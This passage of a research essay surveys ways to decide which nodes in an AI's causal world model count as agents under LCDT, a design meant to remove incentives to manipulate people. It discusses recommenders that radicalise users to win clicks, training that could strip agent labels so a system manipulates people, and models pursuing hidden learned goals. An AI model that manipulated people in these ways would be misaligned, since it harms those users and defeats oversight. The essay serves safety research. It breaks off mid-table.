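Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between the two kinds of description into a calculation. A *device* hypothesis specifies directly how a system responds to each input. An *agent* hypothesis specifies a goal and predicts that the system will do what best achieves it. The observer starts by giving the two kinds of hypothesis equal probability, then updates on the system's behaviour by Bayes' rule:

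P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Here *A* is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent hypotheses, averaged over all the goals considered, and *D* is the corresponding probability under the device hypotheses.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. A device was a table that gave a move for each combination of the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. With 24 combinations and four possible moves, there are over 10¹⁴ such tables. An agent headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with an unknown rate of mistakes. Their results translate into these odds:

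| What the triangle did | Favoured explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Made 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The third row shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so getting there at all was good evidence that the triangle was heading for it.

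The odds depend on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away and went to a different one. The device explanation fitted this path much better than the explanation that the triangle was an agent with a single fixed goal. But when Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, the odds were about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of the agent explanation.

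The odds also depend on how the observer penalises complexity. One standard method halves a device's starting probability for every extra bit in the program that describes it. But a program can contain a planner and a goal, so the observer can describe any agent as a device by adding a planner, which takes a fixed number of extra bits. However long a system behaves like an agent, the evidence against its being a device can never exceed that number of bits. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow programs as well, which makes devices that plan less probable. Almost everything may then look like an agent, because the agent hypotheses aren't penalised for the time planning takes. To compensate, they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

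This approach can count a frozen policy as an agent when the adaptation test would not. One of Orseau and colleagues' examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network reacts only to the current position, and it would keep playing the same way if winning began to have different consequences. But a description of it as a device would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. If the network were therefore labeled an agent, an LCDT system playing against it would have to plan as though its own moves had no effect on the network's replies.

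Giving each of the four directions an equal chance every time would have predicted the random moves in the last row of the table slightly better than either explanation did. The calculation still divides all the probability between agent and device, so it can favour one of them even when neither predicts well.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how much better than chance an observer can predict what a system does by supposing that it is pursuing a particular goal.

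Since real agents make mistakes, the observer needs a way to predict what an imperfect one would do. For each average level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as it can be. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) Such a policy assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. The observer then uses whichever of these policies best predicts the system's behaviour. In slightly simplified notation, the score of a policy π for a utility function *U* is:

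MEG(π, *U*) = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(*d* | *x*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

- *m* is one of the maximum-entropy policies for *U*.
- *d* is what the system chose, *x* is what it observed beforehand, and *m*(*d* | *x*) is the probability that *m* gave to that choice.
- *n* is the number of options, so 1/*n* is the probability that a guesser would have given to the choice.
- Σ adds up the system's decisions, and E averages over what it actually does under π.

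For a single choice, *m* gives each option a probability proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility), where *β* represents how rational the agent is. When *β* is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as *β* grows, it takes the best option more reliably.

In the paper's example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell which side it is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes to the cheese 80% of the time, which requires *β* = ln 2. With logarithms to base 2, the average log-probability of its predictions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.72. Giving each side a probability of one half yields −1. The difference is 0.28 bits, or 0.19 in the natural-log units the paper uses.

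| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 |
| 0% | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues point out that a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it, and mention that a minus sign could mark policies that do worse than chance. The unsigned score seems better for labeling agents, because a mouse that reliably avoids cheese is as likely to have a goal as one that reliably seeks it.

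They prove several other properties. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, whereas with an earlier method the mouse would seem more goal-directed if the observer doubled all the utilities. The score is never negative, and its maximum is the sum of log *n* over all the system's decisions. It is zero for any goal the system cannot affect.

When the observer doesn't know the goal, the measure takes the highest score across a set of possible utility functions. Another theorem shows that a system that can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one scores at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. Someone working towards a result next week will therefore also look goal-directed about tomorrow, so a labeller doesn't have to look far into the future to find evidence of an agent. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' terminal edges, the measure can't separate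 goals from means, but LCDT doesn't need that distinction.

### Experiments on the edge of a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts at one end of the top row and has to reach the other end. The squares in between are a cliff, and on 30% of moves the wind pushes the agent one square towards the cliff. The reward is 10 for the goal square, -10 for a cliff square and -1 for any other square. They measured each policy's MEG for this reward and for the best-fitting utility function that a small neural network could find.

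The first experiment used a policy that followed the best route, then made a growing share of its moves random. With one move in ten at random, the policy scored 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting utility function. With half its moves at random, it scored 0.2 and 2.9, and with nine in ten, both scores were below 0.1. The result depends heavily on which goal is tested. With one random move in ten, an observer who considered only the actual reward would have found little sign of an agent, even though a different utility function predicted the policy very well.

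The second experiment used only optimal policies but made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Success at a task is weaker evidence that a system is trying to achieve it when many policies do well. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36, because the optimal policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted this behavior better than the actual reward did.

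With a single goal square, the search for a utility function reached a score of only 34.3, although the actual reward scored 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search can miss the best goal, so its score is only a lower bound. A labeller who relied on it could underrate an agent whose goal was hard to find.

### Predictable things without goals

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the kind of test that Orseau and colleagues propose. The first is that it can't work for systems with only a few possible behaviours. A goal is useful for summarising complicated behaviour, but a rule that only ever chooses left or right is already too short for a goal to compress.

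MEG avoids this problem because it rewards good prediction rather than short descriptions. Over 20 trials, the mouse's 0.28 bits per choice add up to about 5.6 bits on average, or odds of 47 to 1 against the mouse choosing at random.

But simple mechanisms can also score well, because MEG compares the goal's predictions only with chance and not with those of a mechanical explanation. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one gets a full score for the goal of keeping the room comfortable. The person and the voice-operated lock from the earlier example also get the same score. Suppose someone asks for the door to be opened half the time, and the observer tests the goal of having it open exactly when someone has asked. The person and the lock each achieve this 90% of the time, which gives a score of 0.53 bits.

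Bennett's point about the animal suggests solving this problem by watching the person and the lock in a wider range of situations. If the door jammed, the person might push harder, look for a key or go round to the back, while the lock would release its catch as usual. One goal would predict all of the person's responses, but a device hypothesis would have to list them separately.

Kenton and colleagues' second objection concerns things that suit a purpose by accident, like the rock that blocks a pipe. If a modeller treated the rock's size as a choice among eight values, only one of which blocked the pipe, the rock would get the maximum MEG of 3 bits. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying their measure to data from interventions, which would combine the two tests, might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work. However, MEG gives the same answer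 whether or not the modeller has drawn mechanism variables, whereas Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example only if they are drawn.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that any test based on behaviour alone is circular. If observers infer agency only from behaviour, behaviour becomes the criterion for agency, and a system that merely mimics an agent will pass. They instead propose a necessary condition on a system's inner workings, which is that its own activity must change the rules by which it processes information. Simple reflexes and ordinary thermostats fail this condition.

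The charge of circularity depends on agency being more than a pattern of behaviour, which Dennett denies, so the dispute is about how to define agency. For LCDT, a mimic that gave in to threats exactly as a person does would also need to be labelled an agent, because a planner would have the same reason to threaten it. Kagan and colleagues also mention a skilled poker player who loses through bad luck. This is a problem only for tests based on results, and MEG scores the player's choices.

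### Missing cheese and other hard cases

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes situations in which MEG fails. In one, a mouse wants cheese in a grid that has none. Every path is equally good, so a determined search looks the same as random wandering. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

If the only outcomes in the model are getting the cheese or falling into the black hole, MEG is zero in both cases, since no policy does better than any other. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score in the grid without cheese, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. This does no harm if the observer labels only systems with a clearly positive score. A more serious problem is that the hungry mouse has a goal but isn't labelled. MacDermott and colleagues reply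 that the score measures only the evidence that a set of variables provides, and a lack of evidence doesn't show that a goal is absent. To detect the mouse's goal, the observer would have to watch it somewhere with cheese.

The objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or simply not to be hungry, and its path through the grid is consistent with all three. This ambiguity would be a serious obstacle to finding out exactly what the mouse wants, but it matters less for LCDT, because any of these goals would justify labelling the mouse an agent.

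The choice of variables raises a similar question, and this choice can change the score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that replacing a yes-or-no variable with a finer one may raise or lower MEG. If the outcomes include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get a full score, because its goal can be defined as doing exactly what it does. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little.

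Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that watch each other while both are choosing where to go. Each choice affects the other, so the graph contains a loop and the usual calculations no longer apply. Methods from game theory can handle the loop, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a practical difficulty for LCDT, which is designed for worlds that contain other agents.

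They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score measures how well a model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself. They do not object to using such scores as tools if people make their assumptions clear. Orseau and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they call their own definition of agency relative. A relative score can still support a labelling rule, because two modellers who use the same variables and test the same goals will get the same result. But they need to agree on the variables and goals before they see the scores, or each could choose the ones that give the label they prefer.

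### Weak goals and weak abilities

A system may also score badly because it is no good at getting what it wants. This matters for labelling, because a clumsy or confused person is still an agent and may be easier to manipulate than most. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring how fully language models use the abilities they have. Their score compares three average results on a task:

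GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

As an invented example, suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, and a model with certain skills could build one as high as 18 cm. If the model builds a 17 cm tower, it scores two thirds. If it reaches 18 cm, it scores 1, even if a more skilful model could have built a higher tower.

To estimate what a model could do, the researchers used simulated block tasks that they could split into subtasks. In one task, the model had to pick two blocks from a set of three to five of unknown height and stack them into the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings had a typical error of 10%. The researchers first had each model estimate the height of one block as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built with errors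 of that size.

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025. On the tasks that involved measuring, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to using their full abilities, and most of the others fell well short. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers. The length of the conversation didn't explain most of the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time. Encouraging the model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

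The score separated effort from success. No model perfectly completed the task of planning two towers and then building them despite interruptions, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them.

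An observer can use this method to label agents only if they already know the goal and how to divide up the task. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt. They note that training may have given the models other aims, such as keeping their answers short. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing one of those aims, so a low score is a poor reason not to call it an agent.

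In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found signs of a competing goal in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They had the model move through grids to a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. The researchers suspect it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who tested only the stated goal would treat these moves as noise, although the goal of reaching the key predicts many of them.

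They also tested whether the model's mistakes came from false beliefs. They trained a second network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches must be luck, since two of the four directions are often equally good. It is also unclear whether the model was using this map, because altering its activity where they had read the map, one layer at a time, didn't change its moves. Still, the result suggests that many of its failures came from misjudging where things were rather than from not pursuing the goal.

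Beliefs can also make a competent system hard to predict. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best average result, and knows exactly how well each works on its usual patients. It then has to treat patients whose blood pressure is held at a certain level by another drug. The paper constructs two causal models that fit everything the AI has seen. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer who knows the AI's goal, but not which model it relies on, can't tell which treatment it will choose.

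An LCDT system often has to plan for situations that nobody has observed, so it can't assume that a goal that predicted someone's past choices will predict the next one. The label "agent" is safer to rely on, because the medical AI chooses its treatment for the sake of the result under either model, and an observer can know this without knowing which treatment it will choose.

### Choosing a threshold

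Both of these measurements give a number, but LCDT either deletes an arrow or keeps it. A designer therefore has to decide how high the number must be for a node to get a label, unless LCDT is changed to weaken arrows by degrees.

The threshold means something different for each measurement. Orseau and colleagues' probability measures the observer's confidence and will usually approach 0 or 1 as the observer sees more of the system, so its threshold sets how sure the observer must be. MEG measures how much a goal helps to predict each choice, so its threshold sets how reliably a system must pursue its goal. For the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, MEG stays at 0.28 bits per choice however long the observer watches.

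The maximum MEG also grows with the number of decisions and options. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit for one decision and 10 bits for ten, so a fixed threshold would favour systems with more decisions or options. Dividing the score by its maximum would correct for this, but an agent that made one careful decision among a hundred careless ones would then score close to zero. On that scale, a threshold of one half would label both the person at the door and the voice-operated lock as agents, but not the mouse that finds the cheese four times out of five.

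## Leaving the labels to a learned concept or a designer's list

Both kinds of test require someone to choose the variables and set a time limit or a threshold. The builder of an LCDT system might avoid these choices by not defining agency. The system could instead take its labels from a concept of agency that its world model has already learned, or its designers could list the variables they want to protect.

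### A concept the model already has

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggests that the concept of an agent may be a natural abstraction, meaning one that capable learners acquire because it is so useful for predicting the world. A world model with this concept might label agents by default. Shimi and Hubinger thought large language models were good candidates because they learn by predicting text, and much of what people write relies on the idea of agency. For example, it would be hard to predict the next line of a detective story without keeping track of the suspects' motives.

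A commenter under the post thought it was bad news for LCDT that a sufficiently intelligent system would learn about agents one way or another. The reply was that LCDT needs the system to learn about agents, because it needs the labels. The commenter then imagined the system reasoning that it could never influence an agent, but had found inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" that would get it what it wanted. A learned concept therefore helps only if the system applies it everywhere a person appears in its model.

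### Looking for the concept inside language models

The most detailed evidence concerns characters in stories. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave models short stories in which two people, such as Bob and Carla, each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. They found that the models mark each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and store the character and container markers alongside the drink. When a question mentions Bob and his cup, the models use their markers to find the marker for the right drink, then use that marker to retrieve the drink's name.

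To test this, they copied internal activity from the model's run on a donor story into its run on the original story. In one pair, the right answer was coffee for the original and tea for the donor. Copying from late layers of Llama-3-70B changed the answer to tea. Copying from somewhat earlier layers changed it to beer. Beer was the first drink in the original and tea was the first drink in the donor, so the copied activity apparently represented "the first drink" rather than a particular drink.

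This is good evidence that the model keeps the two characters' beliefs separate, but not that it labels them as agents. The stories introduce both characters by name, the questions are about what they believe, and the model uses the same kind of marker for a cup as for Bob.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for something closer to a label. They gave four small open-weight models pairs of sentences to complete, such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing. In each model they found a set of internal connections, called a circuit, that reproduced at least 85% of the difference between the model's preferences in the two sentences. The circuit used 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7–13% in the others. Disabling the 20 most important connections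 removed most of the effect.

The circuits did not always work on other text. When the researchers changed both the sentences and the kind of answer, from words like "engineer" to proper names, the full models were still correct 84–94% of the time, but the original circuits were correct only 5–52% of the time. A circuit used to label agents might therefore miss people in unfamiliar text. The experiment also compared people only with inanimate causes, such as an engineer with a storm. That is the easy part of labelling, and it is unclear how these circuits would respond to a company or a trading program.

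Models seem to have real but fragile records of what other people think. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment on two models with about 7 billion parameters each, in which simple classifiers could separately read a character's false belief and the true state of affairs from the models' activity. The record of the true state was fairly stable, but the record of the character's belief changed with irrelevant variations in the prompt. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similarly separate records in a model that takes video as input. *Mechanist* (2026) describes how, when the separation fails, a model told that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles may answer "Los Angeles" even when asked where the final really is. Such mistakes were widespread across several families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude.

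An LCDT system doesn't need information about James's beliefs to label him an agent, so some of these mistakes would do no harm. But if the model doesn't distinguish his belief from the facts, its graph may have no separate node for him that could be labeled.

Asking the model for its labels may also work less well than reading them from its activity. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studied games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards. In four cases out of five, classifiers that read the model's activity estimated this information more accurately than the model did when asked. Timing may matter too, since a program that reads labels at one stage might not work at another. When Arghal and colleagues decoded a model's plans for crossing a grid, they found more about the layout and later moves before the model had reasoned, and more about the next move afterwards.

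### Training a classifier to recognise goals

If a network's activity does contain a concept of agency, a second program might learn to detect it from examples. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, made an early attempt at something similar. They asked how much likelier a policy π is to come from a process that optimises a randomly chosen reward than from one that picks a policy at random:

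G(π) = P(π | optimise a random reward) / P(π | pick a policy at random)

Since nobody can go through every possible reward, they trained a classifier on policies from both processes. If each process supplies the same number of examples, and *p* is the classifier's probability that a policy came from the optimising process, then G = *p* / (1 − *p*). For example, a policy with *p* = 0.8 has G = 4. A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which only a few states or steps provide, so getting them requires looking further ahead.

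In random environments with ten states and four actions, the most informative feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed less often and tended to reach more states.

For language models, Xu and Rivera replaced sparse rewards with sparse training signals. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, scoring either every token (a word or piece of a word) or one random token per text. They then trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart from their internal activity. On models fine-tuned with a different set of maths problems, the classifier gave the highest probability of sparse training to the model scored on one token, a lower probability to one scored on ten, and the lowest to one scored on every token.

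This shows that the classifier can detect something about how a model was trained, but learning from one token per text probably doesn't make a model more goal-directed. The classifier also examines the model itself, whereas an LCDT system needs to find the other agents that its model represents.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes of this kind can find goals, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard add that a goal may lie partly outside the system that has it. For example, a mouse can learn to search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow.

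These problems are less serious for labelling than for detecting goals in general, because the designer of an LCDT system has to read one world model rather than a thousand and doesn't need to identify any agent's goal. But further training could change how the model represents agents, so the designer would have to retest the classifier after each round.

### Erring on the generous side

Shimi and Hubinger also suggested teaching the system to imitate how people use the intentional stance. They expected it to label too many things as agents, since people often see agents where there are none. Psychological research cited in *LLMorphism* (2026) supports this premise, finding that people attribute minds to animals, natural phenomena, supernatural beings and moving shapes. An LCDT system that labeled too many things as agents might be unable to use the voice-operated lock, but the person at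 the door would still be protected.

Later training can reverse this habit, which language models might be expected to pick up from human writing. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three small open-weight models to rate from 0 to 10 how far various things have minds, and compared their answers with those of 500 people. The models gave lower average ratings than people did to chatbots, other technology, animals and natural things such as the ocean. When the researchers counteracted the models' safety training, the ratings in all four categories rose by between 1.6 and 2.3 points, and all except the rating for animals exceeded the human average. The models' ability to reason about other people's mental states did not change significantly.

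Having a mind is different from being an agent, so a model could deny that a trading program has a mind while still predicting its behaviour from its aims. But these results are a reason not to assume that learned labels will err towards counting things as agents. A model trained to say that AI systems have no minds might not label other AI systems as agents, and an LCDT system that relied on those labels could then manipulate them. A developer who wanted labels that err towards inclusion would have to train the model to produce them, and check that later training hadn't reversed this.

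### A list written by designers

Designers can avoid depending on a learned concept by naming the protected variables themselves, as people usually do when they draw causal influence diagrams. Holtman pointed out that LCDT has a lot in common with work on these diagrams, though the terminology differs. Holtman uses the term "planning world" for the graph that remains after LCDT's cuts.

*Agent Incentives*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, analyses the effect of removing arrows in this way. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if controlling that variable would help it reach its goal. This requires a path of arrows from the system's decision, through the variable, to the system's utility. LCDT's cuts remove such incentives on other agents' decisions. In the planning world, Holtman's own designs instead misrepresent the software that the system is running and leave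 the outside world unchanged.

Holtman gave an example in which a list could work well. A system gets its reward from a sensor, and there are people nearby. If the designers label the people but not the sensor, the system can still plan to earn its reward but has much less incentive to trick the people into helping.

An incomplete list can still be useful, as Holtman said of imperfect labels in general. If a warehouse robot's designers label nine of the ten workers, the robot has no reason to manipulate those nine, but it might concentrate on manipulating the tenth. An incomplete list therefore reduces the number of people at risk but doesn't ensure that nobody is manipulated.

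Even a complete list would not prevent all trickery. Holtman described a football-playing robot that is better at shooting to the left. In one version, the goalkeeper remembers earlier shots and comes to expect a shot to the left. Under LCDT, the robot treats the keeper's next move as fixed, so its best plan may be to shoot right. Holtman considered this a form of deception and suggested using a random prior to remove the advantage. Shimi disagreed, because the robot's choice would openly reveal its goal.

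### A recommender that optimises predicted clicks

A list can also include the right variable and still fail to protect anyone. In the earlier example, a system that recommends posts might win clicks by making users' opinions more extreme. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks.

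In their graph, the predicted clicks depend on the posts and on this user model. The posts still affect the user's later opinions, but no arrow runs from those opinions to the predicted clicks. The graph therefore implies that the system has no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

Kenton and colleagues object that this depends on how the designers obtained the user model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that past users clicked on 20 out of 100 calm posts and 35 out of 100 angry ones, and that the angry posts got more clicks only because they made people angrier. A model fitted to these records predicts more clicks for angry posts, so the system recommends them. If people's opinions had been harder to change, the angry posts would have got only 15 clicks, and a system using a model fitted to those records would have recommended calm posts.

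The system thus adapts to how posts change opinions, although the original graph shows no such dependence. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each rule, with an arrow from the rule for users' later opinions to the rule for predicted clicks, and another from the rule for predicted clicks to the system's decision rule. They take this path to show that the system influences users in a goal-directed way. They think Everitt and colleagues probably had a different method of predicting clicks in mind, but a reader of the original graph couldn't tell which method it represented.

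LCDT would not solve the problem. If the designers labelled the user's later opinions as an agent's decision, LCDT would delete the arrow from the posts to those opinions. The predictions would stay at 35 clicks for angry posts and 20 for calm ones, because they never depended on that arrow, and the system would still recommend angry posts. If the designers labelled the predicted clicks instead, the system would rate all posts equally. It would be better to change the prediction, for instance by estimating how many clicks each post would get if opinions stayed the same, which would give angry posts 15 and calm ones 20.

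Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysing incentives from a graph like the original is reliable only when no arrows lead into the rules of non-decision variables. This condition is hard to meet in a system with learned parts, because a rule fitted to data depends on whatever produced the data.

### The part that supplies the graph

If the world model is learned, designers don't have to draw the graph themselves, but they must trust the process that builds it. LCDT's guarantee covers only the step in which the system chooses an action from a finished, labelled graph. Shimi explained in the comments that the system consults its world model to produce the final graph, then decides from that graph alone. Learning how people behave, choosing which variables to include and deciding which are agents all happen before the guarantee applies.

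An LCDT system would have trouble using its own decision rule to produce these labels. It assumes it can't influence its later decisions, so it has little reason to learn something now in order to decide better later. The cut doesn't apply to learning. This keeps the world model accurate, but it also means that some other process, such as ordinary neural network training, supplies the labels, and LCDT gives no assurance about what that process will do.

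The door example shows how training could remove a label. The door opens 90% of the time when the person is unlabelled and only 64% of the time when the person is labelled, so if developers train the whole system on how often the door opens, training will favour world models that leave the person unlabelled. The system could then end up manipulating people even if it followed LCDT perfectly throughout.

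Developers could reduce this pressure by training the world model only to make accurate predictions, regardless of how well the system's plans turn out. This training would not push the model to remove the label or to keep it, because the graph predicts the person's behaviour equally well either way.

Shimi and Hubinger hoped an overseer might eventually check that a system was using something like LCDT and that its labelled graph was acceptable. They said this would require a version of LCDT that dealt cleanly with labelling. Collman asked what would stop everything important from being hidden inside one opaque node. Shimi expected a competitive system would need to model people in more detail than that, and thought an overseer would at least know which part of the graph represented a person. Collman replied that a general model of humans might do much of the work of modelling one person,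 and that this general model could still be spread across the graph.

Designers could also combine the two approaches, since Holtman allows for causal models that are partly written by hand and partly learned. They could fix the nodes and labels and use training only to fill in the rules, so that training couldn't remove a label. But the recommender could have been built this way, and its user model still included the effect of posts on opinions. The designers would therefore need to know what data each rule had been fitted to, as well as which nodes were people.

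## The view that agency depends on how the model is drawn

Someone has to choose a causal model's nodes before anyone can test them or list the people in the model. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether something counts as an agent depends on that choice. On this view, nobody can say whether a thermostat is an agent without first fixing a *reference frame*, a set of choices about where the system ends, which variables describe it, and what counts as pursuing a goal or adapting. If the paper is right, two careful designers could identify different agents in the same world without either making a mistake.

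### Four properties and the choices behind them

Abel and colleagues start from Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition of an agent. Under this definition, an agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts what it does to meet them. Abel and colleagues argue that each of these properties depends on a choice.

They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may be an object the person acts on or part of what the person acts and senses with. Similarly, someone describing a program that learns with a neural network could count the whole network as the agent, or only its last few layers. The program's best policy can differ between the two descriptions.

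The source of an action depends on which causes the model includes. A bird is the source of its own flapping, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. An observer can draw this distinction from a causal model only if someone has chosen variables that represent the relevant causes.

Every behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a goal that values every outcome equally fits any behaviour. The observer therefore needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to decide which goals are meaningful.

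Whether a system adapts also depends on what the observer counts as a change. A fixed policy adapts in the sense that its actions vary with the situation, but not in the sense that its function from situations to actions changes. This ambiguity made it hard to say whether a language model with frozen parameters is an agent.

This is a good argument that somebody has to make choices before labelling anything, but a less convincing one that those choices are arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues say they are. For the source of action, they claim only that two plausible sets of variables sometimes give different answers. In other cases, every plausible set might give the same answer, and a person could be one of those cases. Abel and colleagues also say they have no formal definition of a frame and no proof of their main claim. A train's speed depends on the frame too, but physics has a rule for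 converting speeds from one frame to another, and nobody has a general rule of that kind for agent labels.

Kagan and colleagues object that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, not an objective feature of a system. But this consequence doesn't show that the view is false. Their own alternative also requires drawing a boundary around the system. A simple thermostat fails their condition for agency, but a system that includes both the thermostat and the resident who keeps adjusting it meets the condition.

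*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a possible infinite regress. If a system becomes an agent only when an outside agent draws its boundary, then that outside agent needs another to draw its own. This is a serious problem for a theory of how agency first arose, but it matters less to the designer of an LCDT system, who can assume that designers exist.

Other papers accept that what counts as an agent depends partly on the observer. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) treats an agent's norms and beliefs as attributions by an observer, and allows that another observer might attribute different ones to the same system. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to chosen ways of observing a system and chosen spans of time, but denies that this makes the result arbitrary, since its claims compare systems under the same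 choices. A designer could likewise fix these choices in advance and apply them to everything in the model.

### Moving the boundary in a simulated world

In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) build the observer's choice into their experiments. They start with two interacting parts of a system, which the observer has named "agent" and "environment", and measure how each affects the other. They specify the boundary, the scale of observation and the time allowed as part of the experiment.

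Their main simulation is a ring of 210 cells, each of which is either on or off. At every step, a cell updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Ten adjacent cells, the candidate agent, follow one rule, and the other 200 follow another. The researchers flip a cell and compare the next 32 steps with a run in which they left it alone. *X* measures how widely flips inside the candidate agent spread to the environment, and *Y* measures the spread in the other direction. They summarise the balance as:

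α = (*X* − *Y*) / (*X* + *Y*)

A positive α means that the candidate agent affects its surroundings more than they affect it. With one pair of rules, α was −0.438 when the candidate agent was six cells wide and +0.115 when it was twenty cells wide. An observer who took a positive α as a sign of agency would have reached opposite conclusions at the two widths.

LuValle and colleagues caution against reading this as direct evidence for frame-dependence. Widening the region also changed the rule that some cells followed, so the world changed along with the boundary. A clean test would move only the boundary and keep every cell's rule the same.

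Another of their experiments supports Abel and colleagues' point about goals. Two simulated controllers each receive a random binary signal and are scored on how often their output matches it. One is designed to match the signal and the other to invert it. With the same errors in sensing, memory and action, the two transmit the same amount of information at every stage, yet one succeeds 78.8% of the time and the other 21.2%. If the researchers had defined success as producing the opposite of the signal, the scores would have been reversed. The flow of information therefore doesn't determine what a controller is for. Whether a controller is labelled an agent may depend less on how success is defined than the description of its goal does, since a controller that reliably fails at one task reliably succeeds at the opposite one.

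### What the adaptation test concedes

Kenton and colleagues agree that their labels depend on which variables are in the graph. If a modeller leaves out something an agent values but includes its direct causes, their algorithm labels those causes as utilities. If a modeller leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, the algorithm labels those effects as decisions.

They illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. The blueprint affects the thermometer, which affects the readings. Three modellers who include different variables get different labels:

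| Variables in the graph | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correctness of readings |
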